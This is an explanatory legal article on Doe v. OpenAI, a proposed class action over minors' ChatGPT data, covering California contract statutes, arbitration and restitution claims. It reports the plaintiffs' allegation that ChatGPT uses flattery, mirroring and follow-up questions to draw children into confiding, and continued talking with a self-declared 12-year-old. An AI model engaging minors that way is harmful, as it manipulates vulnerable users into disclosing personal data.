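# The demand for OpenAI stock or cash for people who used ChatGPT as minors (Doe v. OpenAI, October 2026)

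## The lawsuit and what it asks for

*Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* is a proposed class action against OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. A mother from Hawaii, suing under the name Jane Doe, filed it on 13 October 2026 in the federal trial court in San Francisco, on behalf of her 12-year-old daughter and 16-year-old son. She alleges that OpenAI collected children's data through ChatGPT without valid parental permission and used it to train its models. She asks for people in the United States who accepted ChatGPT's terms while under 18 to receive a stake in OpenAI, or its value in cash, in proportion to the data each supplied.

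No court has ruled on the lawsuit's claims, and the description of the complaint below comes from press accounts. The most complete account is *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a little-known site, and written from the filing. It matches the other coverage on the parties, the dates and the central demand.

### The parties and the allegations

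The case number is 3:26-cv-11781. The daughter appears in the filing as MC1 and the son as MC2. The defendants are four connected entities: OpenAI Group PBC; OpenAI Holdings, LLC; OpenAI OpCo, LLC; and OpenAI Foundation, formerly OpenAI, Inc. Paul Yetter of Yetter Coleman is the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, and his firm is working with Umberg/Zipser, Sheeren Law and EdTech Law Center.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists thirteen complaints against the company from 13 and 14 October, including *Doe*. State attorneys general brought eight of them, mainly over claims that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, and private individuals who say its products harmed them brought another four. *Doe* is the only one in federal court and the only one entirely about children's data, which the states raise as a secondary claim. Writing about an earlier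 suit over the data behind OpenAI's models, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) had warned that claims about children's privacy might draw regulators' attention. That suit challenged the scraping of text from the web, among other practices, whereas *Doe* concerns only what children themselves typed, photographed or recorded for ChatGPT.

*Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* (Maxwell, 2026) relays the San Francisco Chronicle's account of what the two children shared with ChatGPT. The daughter began in February 2026 with questions about dinner and homework. Later she uploaded selfies because she was worried about acne, and asked about her cheeks and what a normal weight was for her age. Her brother, who had started in January, used ChatGPT for schoolwork and relationship advice and uploaded photos of himself and his surroundings.

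The most damaging detail for OpenAI is the girl's age. ChatGPT's minimum age is 13, but *Demanda contra OpenAI* (Blanco, 2026), drawing on coverage by the technology site CNET, reports that she twice told the chatbot she was 12 and the conversation continued. When she asked why everything made her angry, especially her mother's requests, ChatGPT offered possible reasons, thanked her for telling it and added that being 12 was important context.

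The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to get users to confide in it. They point to its memory of earlier conversations, its follow-up questions, its flattery and the way it mirrors a user's writing style. As evidence of intent, they quote chief executive Sam Altman's remark that people tell ChatGPT the most personal things in their lives and that young people in particular use it as a therapist or life coach. The remark shows that Altman knew users confided in ChatGPT, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI designed the product to make them do so.

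OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's permission. The plaintiffs say that, in practice, a child opens an account by giving a name, stating an age of at least 13 and clicking "Continue", and that OpenAI never contacts a parent. In the statement that Maxwell quotes, Yetter says the company treats the child's click as proof of the parent's consent. The sign-up process is probably the easiest part of the complaint to verify, at least for early 2026, when these two children joined. The legal effect of the click is harder to determine.

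### How a conversation becomes training data

The plaintiffs describe two uses of the data, training and profiling, and the two work quite differently.

The allegation in the headlines is about training. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of taking sensitive data from millions of young users and using it to train the large language models that produce ChatGPT's answers. User data can include more than text. Knowing Machines' *When I use GenAI products like ChatGPT, can they collect my data?* counts written prompts, uploaded images and voice recordings as data that users put into such products.

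Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, small units that are often only part of a word. In English a token averages about four characters, so a hundred tokens come to roughly 75 words. Many current models convert images and sound into tokens as well. During training, the model receives a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next would have been slightly more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

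Users' conversations can enter training at that stage, or later, when developers refine a working model with examples of better and worse answers. A user who marks a reply as bad, or rephrases a question and asks it again, supplies such an example. By default, OpenAI has been able to train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user switches this off. Not every conversation ends up in a model, however, and the press accounts do not establish that these two children's messages did. If they did, they contributed to a very large number of very small changes to the parameters, and nobody could identify which part of the model came from one girl's questions about her skin.

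Blanco connects the allegation about profiles with ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores information about a user and supplies it to the model in later conversations without changing the model itself. OpenAI could delete a stored profile quickly, but removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult and may require retraining it. The demand for part of the company is based mostly on training, because the trained models are what OpenAI sells to everyone else.

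### What the plaintiffs want

In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a large group of people with the same grievance, and the outcome binds the whole group. This makes sense when each person's claim is too small to justify a separate lawsuit. A judge must first certify the class. Until then it is only a proposed class, and the two children represent only themselves. The proposed class covers people who were under 18 when they clicked through ChatGPT's terms, going back to its launch in November 2022, so many of them are now adults.

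What the class would get depends on whether it receives damages or restitution. Damages compensate for what the plaintiff lost, while restitution is measured by what the defendant gained. Suppose a man takes his neighbour's parked car every night without asking, earns $5,000 driving it for a delivery service, and always returns it by morning with a full tank. The neighbour has lost perhaps $50 in wear on the tyres. Damages would be about $50, while restitution could be some or all of the $5,000.

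Doe's lawyers probably chose restitution, which is based on the defendant's gain, because damages for the use of the data might be very small. A child who asked ChatGPT about acne lost no money and got an answer, but a company that trains its models on millions of such conversations could gain a lot. The legal ground for claiming that gain is unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit gained at another's expense without a legal right to it.

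From that starting point the plaintiffs ask for a good deal. Besides certification of a nationwide class and a jury trial, Bot Mutiny reports these requests:

| Request | What the court would be ordering or deciding |
| --- | --- |
| Declaration on consent | OpenAI's method of obtaining parents' consent has no legal effect |
| Declaration on the terms | ChatGPT's terms of use are void for the minors who accepted them |
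| Restitution | OpenAI pays over what it gained from the data |
| Constructive trust | OpenAI holds specific property for the class members and not for itself |
| Disgorgement | OpenAI gives up profits it made from the data, even if the children lost nothing |
| Equity stake or its cash value | Class members receive the part of OpenAI's ownership, or the money, attributable to their data |
| Punitive damages | OpenAI pays a further sum as punishment |
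| Attorneys' fees | OpenAI pays the plaintiffs' lawyers |

The plaintiffs ask for restitution, the constructive trust and disgorgement as alternatives, and a court would not make OpenAI hand over the same gain twice, so the eight requests would not lead to eight separate payments. The two declarations would bring in no money, but the other requests depend on them because a company has a legal right to what it receives under a valid contract.

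The request for an equity stake sets the case apart. An equity stake is a share in the ownership of a company, so its value rises and falls with the company's. Doe's lawyers defend the request by comparing it to a case of stolen grapes that the thief has made into wine. They propose to divide the award according to how many tokens each child put into ChatGPT, so a teenager who talked to the chatbot every day for three years would receive far more than one who tried it once for an essay.

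### Which OpenAI has shares

To award equity, a court would have to determine which of the four defendants could provide it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and has kept a nonprofit in control. Since a restructuring in October 2025, that nonprofit, OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business and is the company in which investors own stock. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. At the restructuring, the Foundation held about 26 percent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest, though later fundraising will have changed those percentages.

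The Foundation is a nonprofit, so it has no owners and no shares in itself to give. The other two defendants are limited liability companies, which have members instead of stockholders. (The complaint that the Florida Attorney General filed in June 2026 describes another such company, OpenAI Global, LLC, which *Doe* does not name.) Only two defendants could therefore provide shares. OpenAI Group could issue new stock, which would dilute every existing shareholder's stake, or the Foundation could give up some of the stock it owns.

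The plaintiffs value OpenAI at over $1 trillion. In March 2026, OpenAI closed a funding round that it said valued the company at $852 billion. The plaintiffs' figure is at least 17 percent higher. It may have been reasonable by October, but it is an assertion in a complaint. The difference matters only if the award is in cash, because a stock award would be the same percentage of the shares at either valuation.

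### Why the case rests on California contract law

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is the federal law most people would expect a lawsuit about children's data to invoke. It requires an online service to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the service is directed at children or its operator actually knows the child's age. The daughter's two statements that she was 12 would be useful evidence in a COPPA case.

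Jane Doe cannot bring a COPPA claim. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce the law, which gives parents no right to sue. A COPPA claim would also fit the proposed class poorly. Her son is 16, and COPPA protects only children under 13, the minimum age for using ChatGPT under OpenAI's terms. Such a claim would not normally lead to a share in the company either, since federal COPPA cases usually result in a civil penalty paid to the government.

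California's rules on contracts with minors have none of these limits. They apply until a person turns 18, and private parties can rely on them. The plaintiffs read them as applying regardless of the age a child typed at sign-up. Blanco, citing the website Open Class Actions, notes that the suit relies on no privacy or consumer protection statute.

The plaintiffs' argument starts with the terms of use, which give OpenAI its permission to use the data. The plaintiffs say that under two California statutes on minors, a child's statement that a parent has agreed does not count as the parent's agreement, and the contract is void, meaning that it never had effect. A voidable contract would bind until the protected party cancelled it. Without a contract, they argue, OpenAI had no permission to use the data, so it has kept a benefit without a legal right to it and owes restitution.

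ChatGPT's terms also contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Companies commonly use such clauses to keep customers from suing as a group, and if this one is enforced, the class action could end before a judge considers the data claims. The plaintiffs argue that the clause is void along with the rest of the terms.

OpenAI's conduct in other litigation suggests that the plaintiffs are right to challenge its terms. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked a judge to dismiss an unrelated privacy suit, arguing that the user's consent to its terms and privacy policy barred all her claims. Someone who accepted those terms as a child can argue that they never applied, while someone who accepted them as an adult has to argue about what they mean.

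The drawback of this approach is that it is new. Doe's lawyers say they are the first to ask California courts to apply these laws to an AI company, and they call the application straightforward. Blanco considers the case an unusual bet and notes that the coverage mentions no precedent in its favour. The question of whether a child's click can create a binding contract may be straightforward, but the step from a void contract to owning part of a company hardly is.

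### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

*OpenAI sued over children safety and data use* (Arntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the lawsuit "misguided" and pointed to its protections for younger users. Blanco adds that the company strongly disagrees with the claims. Maxwell quotes a longer reply from an OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, but he seems to be answering the eight states, not Doe. He cites ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI released in August 2026 with parental controls, break reminders and other safeguards. Common Sense Media has rated that version an "unacceptable risk" because it failed in tests to alert parents to some conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI disputes those findings.

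How well ChatGPT for Teens works has little bearing on this case. Doe's claim is about whether parents agreed to data collection, and a safe product doesn't show that they did. Parental controls might help OpenAI with some families, since a parent who linked their account to a teenager's will find it awkward to deny knowing about the teenager's account. But ChatGPT for Teens came out almost four years after the proposed class period began.

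On the day of filing, the court had not yet assigned a judge or certified a class, according to Blanco. Press coverage up to 5 December 2026 mentions no motion, ruling or amended complaint since then, although the court's docket may contain entries that no outlet has reported. Two months without such activity would be normal at this stage. A defendant in federal court ordinarily has 21 days to respond after being formally served with the complaint, or 60 days from the plaintiff's request if it agrees to waive formal service. If Doe's lawyers made that request on the day they filed and OpenAI agreed, its first response would be due in mid-December.

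## Showing that OpenAI had no right to keep the data

OpenAI's simplest defense will be that the children accepted its terms, which let it use what they typed. The plaintiffs have to defeat that defense before any court will consider awarding them shares or profits, and to do so they will have to show more than that the terms are void.

If the terms are valid, the case is probably over, because the arbitration clause applies and a claim of unjust enrichment is very unlikely to succeed when a contract covers the use of the data. If the terms are void but the children agreed to the use of their data in some other way, OpenAI still has permission to use it. Even if OpenAI had no permission, a judge could decide that free access to ChatGPT was a fair return for the data, in which case the plaintiffs would win both declarations but no money.

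### The four statutes

Under section 6700 of the California Family Code (1992), a minor can make a contract "in the same manner as an adult", without a parent's approval. Most contracts that minors make are voidable, however, because the minor can disaffirm them, which means cancelling them on the ground of having been a minor when making them. Section 6710 allows this before the minor turns 18 or "within a reasonable time afterwards".

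Section 6701 of the Family Code lists the exceptions. A minor cannot "give a delegation of power", make a contract about land or buildings, or make a contract relating to "personal property not in the immediate possession or control of the minor". These contracts are void. In *Burnand v. Irigoyen* (1947), a case about contracts a 17-year-old had signed, the California Supreme Court explained that the minor doesn't need to disaffirm them.

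The newest of the four is section 1568.5 of the California Civil Code (2021). Under it, a minor's statement that a parent or guardian has consented "shall not be considered to be consent for purposes of this ...". The chapter covers consent, one of the requirements for a contract.

*AB 891 (Cunningham)* (2021), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, traces the idea to Facebook's terms, which had users under 18 declare that a parent also agreed to a program that turned their "likes" into advertising. The bill's sponsor, the Children's Advocacy Institute, compared this to a child signing a school permission slip and promising that their parents said it was OK. The Assembly passed the bill 74–0, and the committee knew of no opposition. The committee's chair, Senator Thomas Umberg, co-founded Umberg/Zipser, one of the firms now representing Doe. The law took effect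 in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so it covers the whole proposed class period.

If OpenAI's sign-up works as the plaintiffs describe, it is very close to what the legislators had in mind. The declaration on consent is probably the most likely of the eight requests to succeed.

Winning this argument might not help Doe much, though. Section 1568.5 stops OpenAI from relying on the parent's consent but doesn't affect the child's own consent. A minor can make a contract without a parent, so a judge could accept everything Doe's lawyers say about the "Continue" button and still find that OpenAI and the child had a voidable contract.

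Doe's lawyers can reply by citing the committee, which said the bill's purpose was to ensure that nobody could form a contract solely on a minor's word about parental consent. That sounds like a rule about whether a contract exists. They can also argue that OpenAI's own terms require parental permission, so a child without it arguably never met the condition on which OpenAI offered the contract. OpenAI would respond that a company can waive its own condition, and that it did so by providing the service.

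The argument from OpenAI's terms seems better. Legislators could have made these contracts void by following section 6701, which begins "A minor cannot", but they chose milder wording.

### Why "voidable" would not be enough

For the two named children, a voidable contract might be almost as useful as a void one. A minor can disaffirm a contract without any special wording, and doing so cancels all of it. Jane Doe could disaffirm on her children's behalf and then argue that OpenAI has no contract to rely on.

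It is harder to argue that the rest of the proposed class disaffirmed, or canceled, the contract. Only the minor or the minor's legal representative can disaffirm, and OpenAI can point out that millions of class members have never tried. Those who turned 18 in early 2023 may have waited too long, and those who still use ChatGPT appear to want to keep the contract. If the terms are void, these problems disappear because there is nothing to cancel.

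The plaintiffs would also avoid an argument about timing if the terms were void. If the terms are only voidable, OpenAI can say that it trained its models under a contract in force at the time, and that a cancellation years later doesn't make the earlier gain unjust. The plaintiffs would reply that cancellation treats the contract as if it had never existed.

If OpenAI's terms are void, so is their choice of California law, and Doe's lawyers would need another reason to apply that law to two children who live in Hawaii. In an earlier case about minors on Facebook, a federal judge relied partly on Facebook's choice of California law in deciding whether California's Family Code protected children in other states, according to JD Supra. Doe's lawyers would most likely argue instead that OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and made its decisions about data there. They can't easily rely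 on other states' laws. *CyberInfants* (2012), an article in the Pepperdine Law Review, describes the general American doctrine as one that lets minors avoid online terms, which makes the terms voidable rather than void.

### What the Facebook cases decided

Two lawsuits against Facebook tested section 6701 on online terms, and they came out differently.

The more damaging case for Doe arose from Facebook's practice of showing users' names and profile pictures to their friends in paid posts, which its terms allowed. *Court Rules That Kids Can Be Bound By Facebook's Member Agreement* (2014), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that a group of minors opted out of a settlement over this practice and sued under an Illinois law on the commercial use of people's identities. They lost in the trial court and again in *C.M.D. v. Facebook, Inc.* (2015), before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the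 Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from the federal courts in California.

The minors argued that they had delegated a power to Facebook by accepting its terms. The Ninth Circuit held that delegating a power means appointing an agent to act on the minor's behalf and for the minor's benefit, and Facebook had used the names and pictures for itself. This ruling is a problem for Doe because her whole case is that OpenAI used the children's data for its own profit, and the more strongly she proves that, the harder it is to argue that OpenAI was their agent.

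This half of the section 6701 argument looks close to hopeless. In *I.B. ex rel. Fife v. Facebook, Inc.* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already rejected a similar argument, contrasting a purchase from Facebook with an older case in which a child performer let a talent agent endorse his paychecks and keep a commission. Doe's lawyers are attacking the permission for training, which OpenAI doesn't do on a child's behalf, so it would not help them much to argue that ChatGPT is more like an agent than Facebook was because it does tasks for its users.

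They have a stronger argument under the exception for personal property. The Ninth Circuit read that exception as stopping minors from contracting away future rights, and held in a single sentence that the permission given to Facebook did not involve such rights. Doe can argue that ChatGPT's terms do. A child who clicks "Continue" on her first day gives OpenAI permission to use conversations, photos and recordings that don't exist yet and may accumulate for years. Once she sends them, they are stored on OpenAI's servers, and she cannot remove them from a trained model.

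OpenAI would answer that she controls each message until she sends it, and that the terms never oblige her to send another. This is a good answer, because a ChatGPT user can close the app, whereas a 17-year-old who signs away an inheritance she expects at 25 will lose it whatever she wants by then. The next section takes up the prior question of whether a conversation is personal property at all.

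Doe's lawyers will prefer to discuss *I.B.*, which involved two boys and a game called Ninja Saga. One boy asked his mother to put $20 on her credit card for Facebook Credits, the site's virtual currency, and paid her back in cash. Facebook had stored the card details, and he then spent several hundred dollars of her money, believing it was game money. The other boy took his parents' debit card and charged more than $1,000 to it, of which Facebook refunded $59.90.

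Facebook argued that the personal property exception covers only what a minor buys or sells, not the money used to pay. Judge Claudia Wilken disagreed, because the statute applies to a contract "relating to any personal property" outside the minor's possession or control, and she read "any" to include that money. She allowed the claim that the purchases were void to proceed.

That broad reading helps Doe, but the facts don't match hers very well. The money belonged to the boys' parents, while a girl's selfie and her worries about her skin are her own. Judge Wilken was also deciding only whether the claim was plausible enough to continue, and there was no final ruling on it because Facebook settled the case in 2016 (Consumer Federation of America, 2019).

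Of the two, *C.M.D.* carries more weight. It came later, from a higher court, and it concerned permission to use personal information, which is much closer to Doe's facts than a purchase is. But the Ninth Circuit designated it as unpublished, so it isn't binding precedent. Its reasoning on personal property is also thin, and it predates section 1568.5 by six years. A district judge could reach a different result, though most would probably follow it.

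The two cases are also consistent on disaffirmance. In *C.M.D.* the minors kept using Facebook after they sued, which the Ninth Circuit took to mean that they did not want to cancel the contract. They could not keep the parts they liked and reject the advertising clause. In *I.B.* the boys wanted to cancel their purchases, and the district court let them pursue that claim even though at least one of them had already spent the credits. So a minor can cancel a contract after using its benefits, but has to stop using them. Doe's children would presumably have to stop using ChatGPT to cancel their contracts with OpenAI.

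Judge Wilken also held that parents cannot disaffirm a child's contract in their own right. Jane Doe avoids that obstacle by suing on her children's behalf.

### Who decides about the arbitration clause

More recent cases about minors and online terms have mostly concerned arbitration, and the accounts of them don't mention a ruling on section 6701. The cases matter to Doe because OpenAI could use the same arguments to end the class action early.

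An arbitration clause often contains a delegation provision, which is an agreement that the arbitrator will also decide whether the clause itself is valid. (This is unrelated to a "delegation of power" under section 6701.) Under federal law, a court treats the terms of use, the arbitration clause and the delegation provision as three separate agreements, one inside another. If someone challenges only the terms as a whole, the delegation provision still applies, and the court must send the dispute to the arbitrator.

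In *J.R. v. Electronic Arts Inc.* (2024), the California Court of Appeal gave minors a way around this obstacle. J.R. had bought virtual currency in the video game *Apex Legends*. He filed a proposed class action that included a claim for unjust enrichment, and stopped playing about two weeks later. When the company asked for arbitration, he signed a declaration disaffirming in full any agreement he had accepted through his account.

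Electronic Arts said J.R. should have mentioned the delegation provision specifically. The trial judge thought it made "no sense" for the outcome to depend on four extra words, and the Court of Appeal agreed. Because "any" agreement meant every agreement, J.R. had cancelled all three, which left nothing for an arbitrator to decide.

Federal judges have been less receptive. *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, 2025) describes *Williams v. Moon Active*, a decision from the district where Doe filed. Lawyers for a girl who had played the mobile game Coin Master wrote to the company disaffirming "all contracts". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that this challenged the terms as a whole, and sent the case to arbitration. She distinguished *J.R.* because J.R. had disaffirmed "any" contract, while the girl had disaffirmed "all contracts".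 That distinction is hard to defend, because the Court of Appeal had read "any" to mean "every".

Other courts have reached the same result. Courthouse News reports that Judge Huie left disaffirmance to the arbitrator in a suit by six children against Epic Games, while acknowledging that the state court had ruled the opposite way. *Recent decision provides roadmap to compel arbitration of claims asserted by minors*, by the law firm Vedder, describes a case against the gaming platform Roblox in which the court found that a parent and child had agreed to arbitrate by clicking "Sign Up" just above a notice about the arbitration clause.

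Federal judges do not have to follow *J.R.* on a question of federal arbitration law. If Doe could argue only that the contract was voidable, OpenAI would probably win.

The claim that the terms are void could help most here. In *Williams*, the judge started from the premise that the girl and the company had formed a contract, because California lets minors contract like adults until they disaffirm. A minor whose agreement falls under section 6701 can argue that no contract was ever formed. Courts, not arbitrators, generally decide that question.

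However, arguing that the contract is void won't by itself keep the question in court. In *Buckeye Check Cashing v. Cardegna* (2006), borrowers argued that a loan agreement was void because the interest rate was illegal, and that its arbitration clause was therefore void too. The U.S. Supreme Court sent that question to the arbitrator and held that the difference between void and voidable did not matter. But it left open a separate group of cases, including those about whether a signer had the mental capacity to agree. Doe needs her children's claims to fall within that group.

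The layout of California's codes gives her some support. The legislature put section 6701 in a chapter headed "Capacity to Contract" and section 1568.5 in one headed "Consent", and both capacity and consent are conditions for forming a contract. It put the power to disaffirm in its own chapter. The argument is respectable, but it works only if section 6701 covers ChatGPT's terms or section 1568.5 does more than remove the parent's consent.

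Doe's lawyers could easily prepare for a ruling that there was a contract by having both children disaffirm the terms, the arbitration clause and the delegation provision, naming each one. Press accounts of the complaint do not mention such a step. Disaffirming all three would satisfy even the rule in *Williams*, at least for these two children, but much would still depend on the wording of the arbitration clause in the version of the terms that each child accepted.

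If OpenAI wins on this point, each child would have to bring a separate claim in private for a share of the company proportional to that child's own messages, and hardly anyone would do so.

### Permission without a contract

Suppose the judge agrees that the terms are void. OpenAI can still say that the children gave it permission.

People can give permission without a contract, as when someone lends a neighbour a ladder. Outside contract law, courts sometimes accept a minor's consent if the minor was old enough to understand what was happening. A 16-year-old who asks ChatGPT for relationship advice obviously wants OpenAI's computers to process the question. It's much less obvious that he agreed to its use in training future models, and if the terms are void, OpenAI can't rely on them to show that he did. Adults would find it harder to argue that they hadn't agreed, because California courts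 presume that an adult who accepted a website's terms read and understood them.

The daughter's position is stronger than her brother's. COPPA requires parental consent at her age, and her own consent could hardly replace it, although OpenAI may dispute that telling a chatbot she was 12 counts as telling the company. She cannot sue under COPPA, but in *Jones v. Google* (2023) the Ninth Circuit held that COPPA does not block state-law claims over conduct it forbids. A violation could therefore support her argument that OpenAI had no right to the data. This would not help users aged 13 to 17, because COPPA does not cover them.

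### The elements of unjust enrichment

California courts usually say that unjust enrichment has two elements: the defendant received a benefit and unjustly kept it at the plaintiff's expense.

California courts disagree about whether unjust enrichment is a claim at all. Several state appeal courts have held that it is only a principle behind other claims, or another name for restitution. In *Astiana v. Hain Celestial* (2015), the Ninth Circuit told trial judges to treat a claim labelled "unjust enrichment" as one in quasi-contract, an obligation to repay that the law imposes even though the parties never agreed to it. The California Supreme Court allowed a claim of this type in the same year, when it let an insurer seek repayment from lawyers who had allegedly overbilled it. A federal judge is therefore unlikely to throw out Doe's claim because of its name, but may refuse restitution if ordinary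 damages would be an adequate remedy.

A valid contract would be a much more serious obstacle. If two parties have agreed on who gets what, a court won't replace their bargain with one it finds fairer. OpenAI's terms allow it to use what people type to develop and improve its services. While those terms stand, the user has agreed to OpenAI's gain from training. Courts do award restitution when a contract is unenforceable, and plaintiffs can argue in the alternative that there was no valid contract. The whole claim therefore depends on the minors' contract statutes.

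The Ninth Circuit's decision in *In re Facebook Internet Tracking* (2020) removed most of the difficulty that the phrase "at the plaintiff's expense" seems to pose for children who lost no money. Facebook had used code embedded in other websites, such as its "Like" button, to record which pages its users visited even after they had logged out. It compiled the records into profiles and profited by selling advertising. The users could not show that they had lost anything, because their browsing histories were worth as much to them as before.

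The court held that California law gives people a right to profits that others unjustly earn from their data, even if they suffered no matching loss and never planned to sell the data. This is the most useful appellate ruling for Doe because it concerns personal data and comes from the court whose decisions bind the judge in her case.

The Facebook ruling doesn't settle what counts as unjust. The court was deciding whether the users had enough at stake to sue and whether their claims could go ahead, and it did not order Facebook to pay anything. The users also said the profits were unjust because Facebook had led them to believe that it would not track them once they logged out. Doe's children typed their questions into ChatGPT themselves, and unless the terms are void, nothing comparable makes OpenAI's gain unjust.

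*Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) shows how a claim like this can fail at the start of a case. The novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors sued OpenAI for training its models on their books, and included a claim for unjust enrichment. The authors had never dealt with OpenAI, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed that claim, with permission to try again, because they had not alleged that OpenAI obtained the benefit from them through mistake, fraud, coercion or request.

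Doe can meet that requirement more easily. OpenAI invited her children to use ChatGPT, and the chatbot asked them follow-up questions, which looks like a request in the ordinary sense of the word. The allegations about memory, flattery and mirroring are useful here because they describe how OpenAI got the children to hand over the benefit, though they might seem to belong in a product safety case. Doe doesn't have to prove that OpenAI manipulated anyone. If she also alleges fraud, federal rules require more detail, and a judge could reasonably ask who misled whom.

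Press coverage of *Doe* has not discussed copyright law, but OpenAI may well raise it. A child who types an essay into ChatGPT is its author, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to a complaint about copying. Later in 2024, the judge in *Tremblay* dismissed the unfair competition claim on that ground. Doe's lawyers would say that their claim concerns private information and the protection of minors rather than authorship. They are probably right about selfies sent out of worry over acne, but OpenAI would have a better case for a long story or a school essay.

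### Whether free use of ChatGPT was a fair exchange

OpenAI could concede every point so far and still argue that the children got something for their data. ChatGPT answered their questions and helped with their homework for free, even though each use costs OpenAI money. It is as if the man who borrows his neighbour's car at night, in the earlier example, left a bag of groceries on the seat every morning. If both sides gained, the enrichment may not be unjust.

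California law supports a strong reply, because a minor who cancels a contract does not have to return what he received or pay for it. The decision in *I.B.* cites *Berg v. Traylor* (2007), in which a child actor cancelled an agreement with his personal manager and did not have to pay her commissions, although she had already done much of the work. The court in *Berg* explained that anyone who supplies goods or services to a minor "does so at her own risk". When Facebook complained in *I.B.* that the boys would get a windfall, Judge Wilken answered that the company could have avoided the problem by not dealing with minors.

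OpenAI is in the same position, and arguably a worse one, because its own terms required a parental permission that it did not check.

The reply has limits. These cases let minors keep what they received and recover what they paid, but Doe's children paid nothing in cash and want a share of what OpenAI built. The protection for minors was not meant to measure that kind of gain, and *Berg* offers no guidance on it. Judge Wilken also noted that cancelling a minor's contract is an equitable matter, so the trial judge has broad discretion to reach a fair result. A judge might let the children keep the homework help for free and still count it against their demand for part of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

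OpenAI's treatment of other customers' data bears on this defence. Its published policy has been not to train on data from business products, such as ChatGPT Enterprise or the interface that software developers use, unless the customer allows it. For personal accounts, the policy has been to train on the data unless the user turns off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". The business policy also covers universities with ChatGPT Edu, so a 17-year-old college student's data is excluded from training by default if she uses her university account, but not if she uses her own.

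Since September 2025, parents have also been able to use parental controls to turn off training for a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. If OpenAI changed the training default when it released ChatGPT for Teens, that would limit the claims only for the period after the release.

The contrast with business customers shows that OpenAI can run ChatGPT without training on people's conversations, but not that it singled out children. Adults with personal accounts have had the same default as children. Business customers also negotiate, pay, and would take their trade secrets elsewhere if OpenAI trained on them.

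By default, OpenAI has also kept data from people who pay for a personal subscription, which makes it harder to believe that users gave their data in exchange for a free service. OpenAI can answer that anyone who objects can change the setting and keep using ChatGPT for free. That may help it on consent, at least with older teenagers who knew about the setting. But if a child could refuse and still use ChatGPT for free, then giving up data was not a condition of using it.

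## Claiming the value of the product and not only the data

If OpenAI had no right to the children's data, it would owe something for it, but perhaps very little, because a child's questions about dinner and homework would sell for almost nothing on their own. To ask for part of the company, the plaintiffs need a rule that bases their claim on the value of what OpenAI made with the data, and they rely on an old example about stolen grapes.

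The complaint, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, says that someone whose stolen grapes were made into wine could recover "the value of the wine, not the grapes". If the grapes were worth $100 and the wine sells for $1,000, the grower could claim the full $1,000 under that rule, even though the thief supplied the skill, barrels and time. The plaintiffs compare the conversations to the grapes and OpenAI's trained models to the wine, and they treat the value of the company as the value of the models.

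The comparison doesn't support that last step. A grower who recovers the value of the wine gets no shares in the winery. OpenAI also has researchers, computing contracts and a famous name, and its investors are paying partly for models it hasn't built yet. The plaintiffs can answer that nearly all of this exists to make and sell models. But even a court that fully accepted the comparison would award them only the value of certain models, and they would need a further argument for a stake in the business.

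### California's rules on accession

The comparison has a basis in California statute. Accession is the body of property law that determines who owns a thing made with another person's materials. California's accession rules are nine short sections of the Civil Code dating from 1872, and the suit reportedly invokes the last three. Justia's *Accession To Personal Property* (2010) reproduces all nine, and FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* gives the same wording for the most important one, section 1031, as of January 2026.

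| Section | Situation | What the owner of the materials can get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1025–1027 | Two owners' things become one, and nobody can separate them without damage | The whole, after paying for the rest, if the owner's part is the principal one. Otherwise, payment for the lesser part, unless the other owner gives up the whole |
| 1028 | Someone makes a thing from another person's materials | The thing, after paying for the work. If the work is worth more than the materials, only the value of the materials |
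| 1029 | The maker also uses materials of his own, and none are destroyed | A share in proportion to the materials. The maker's share also counts the price of his work |
| 1030 | Several owners' materials form a mixture with no principal part | Separation if it is convenient. If not, a share based on the quantity, quality and value of the materials |
| 1031 | Someone wilfully uses another person's materials without consent | The product, if its identity can be traced |
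| 1032 | Someone uses materials without the owner's knowledge to make a different product | The same materials back, or their value. An owner entitled to the product can take its value instead |
| 1033 | Someone wrongfully uses another person's materials | Damages as well |

The remedy depends on whether the maker knew the materials belonged to someone else. A winemaker who mistakenly uses $100 of another person's grapes to make wine worth $1,000 keeps the wine under section 1028 and pays the grower $100. If he knew whose grapes they were, section 1031 gives the grower the wine without requiring her to pay for his work. Section 1032 lets her take $1,000 instead of the wine, and section 1033 lets her claim damages as well. The plaintiffs use these rules to claim the value of the product and not only the value of the data.

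Section 1032 applies only when the owner didn't know about the use. The children knew they were sending messages to ChatGPT, so the plaintiffs would have to argue that the children didn't know the messages were used for training. That is easy to believe of a 12-year-old but harder to believe of a 17-year-old who had found the setting that turns training off.

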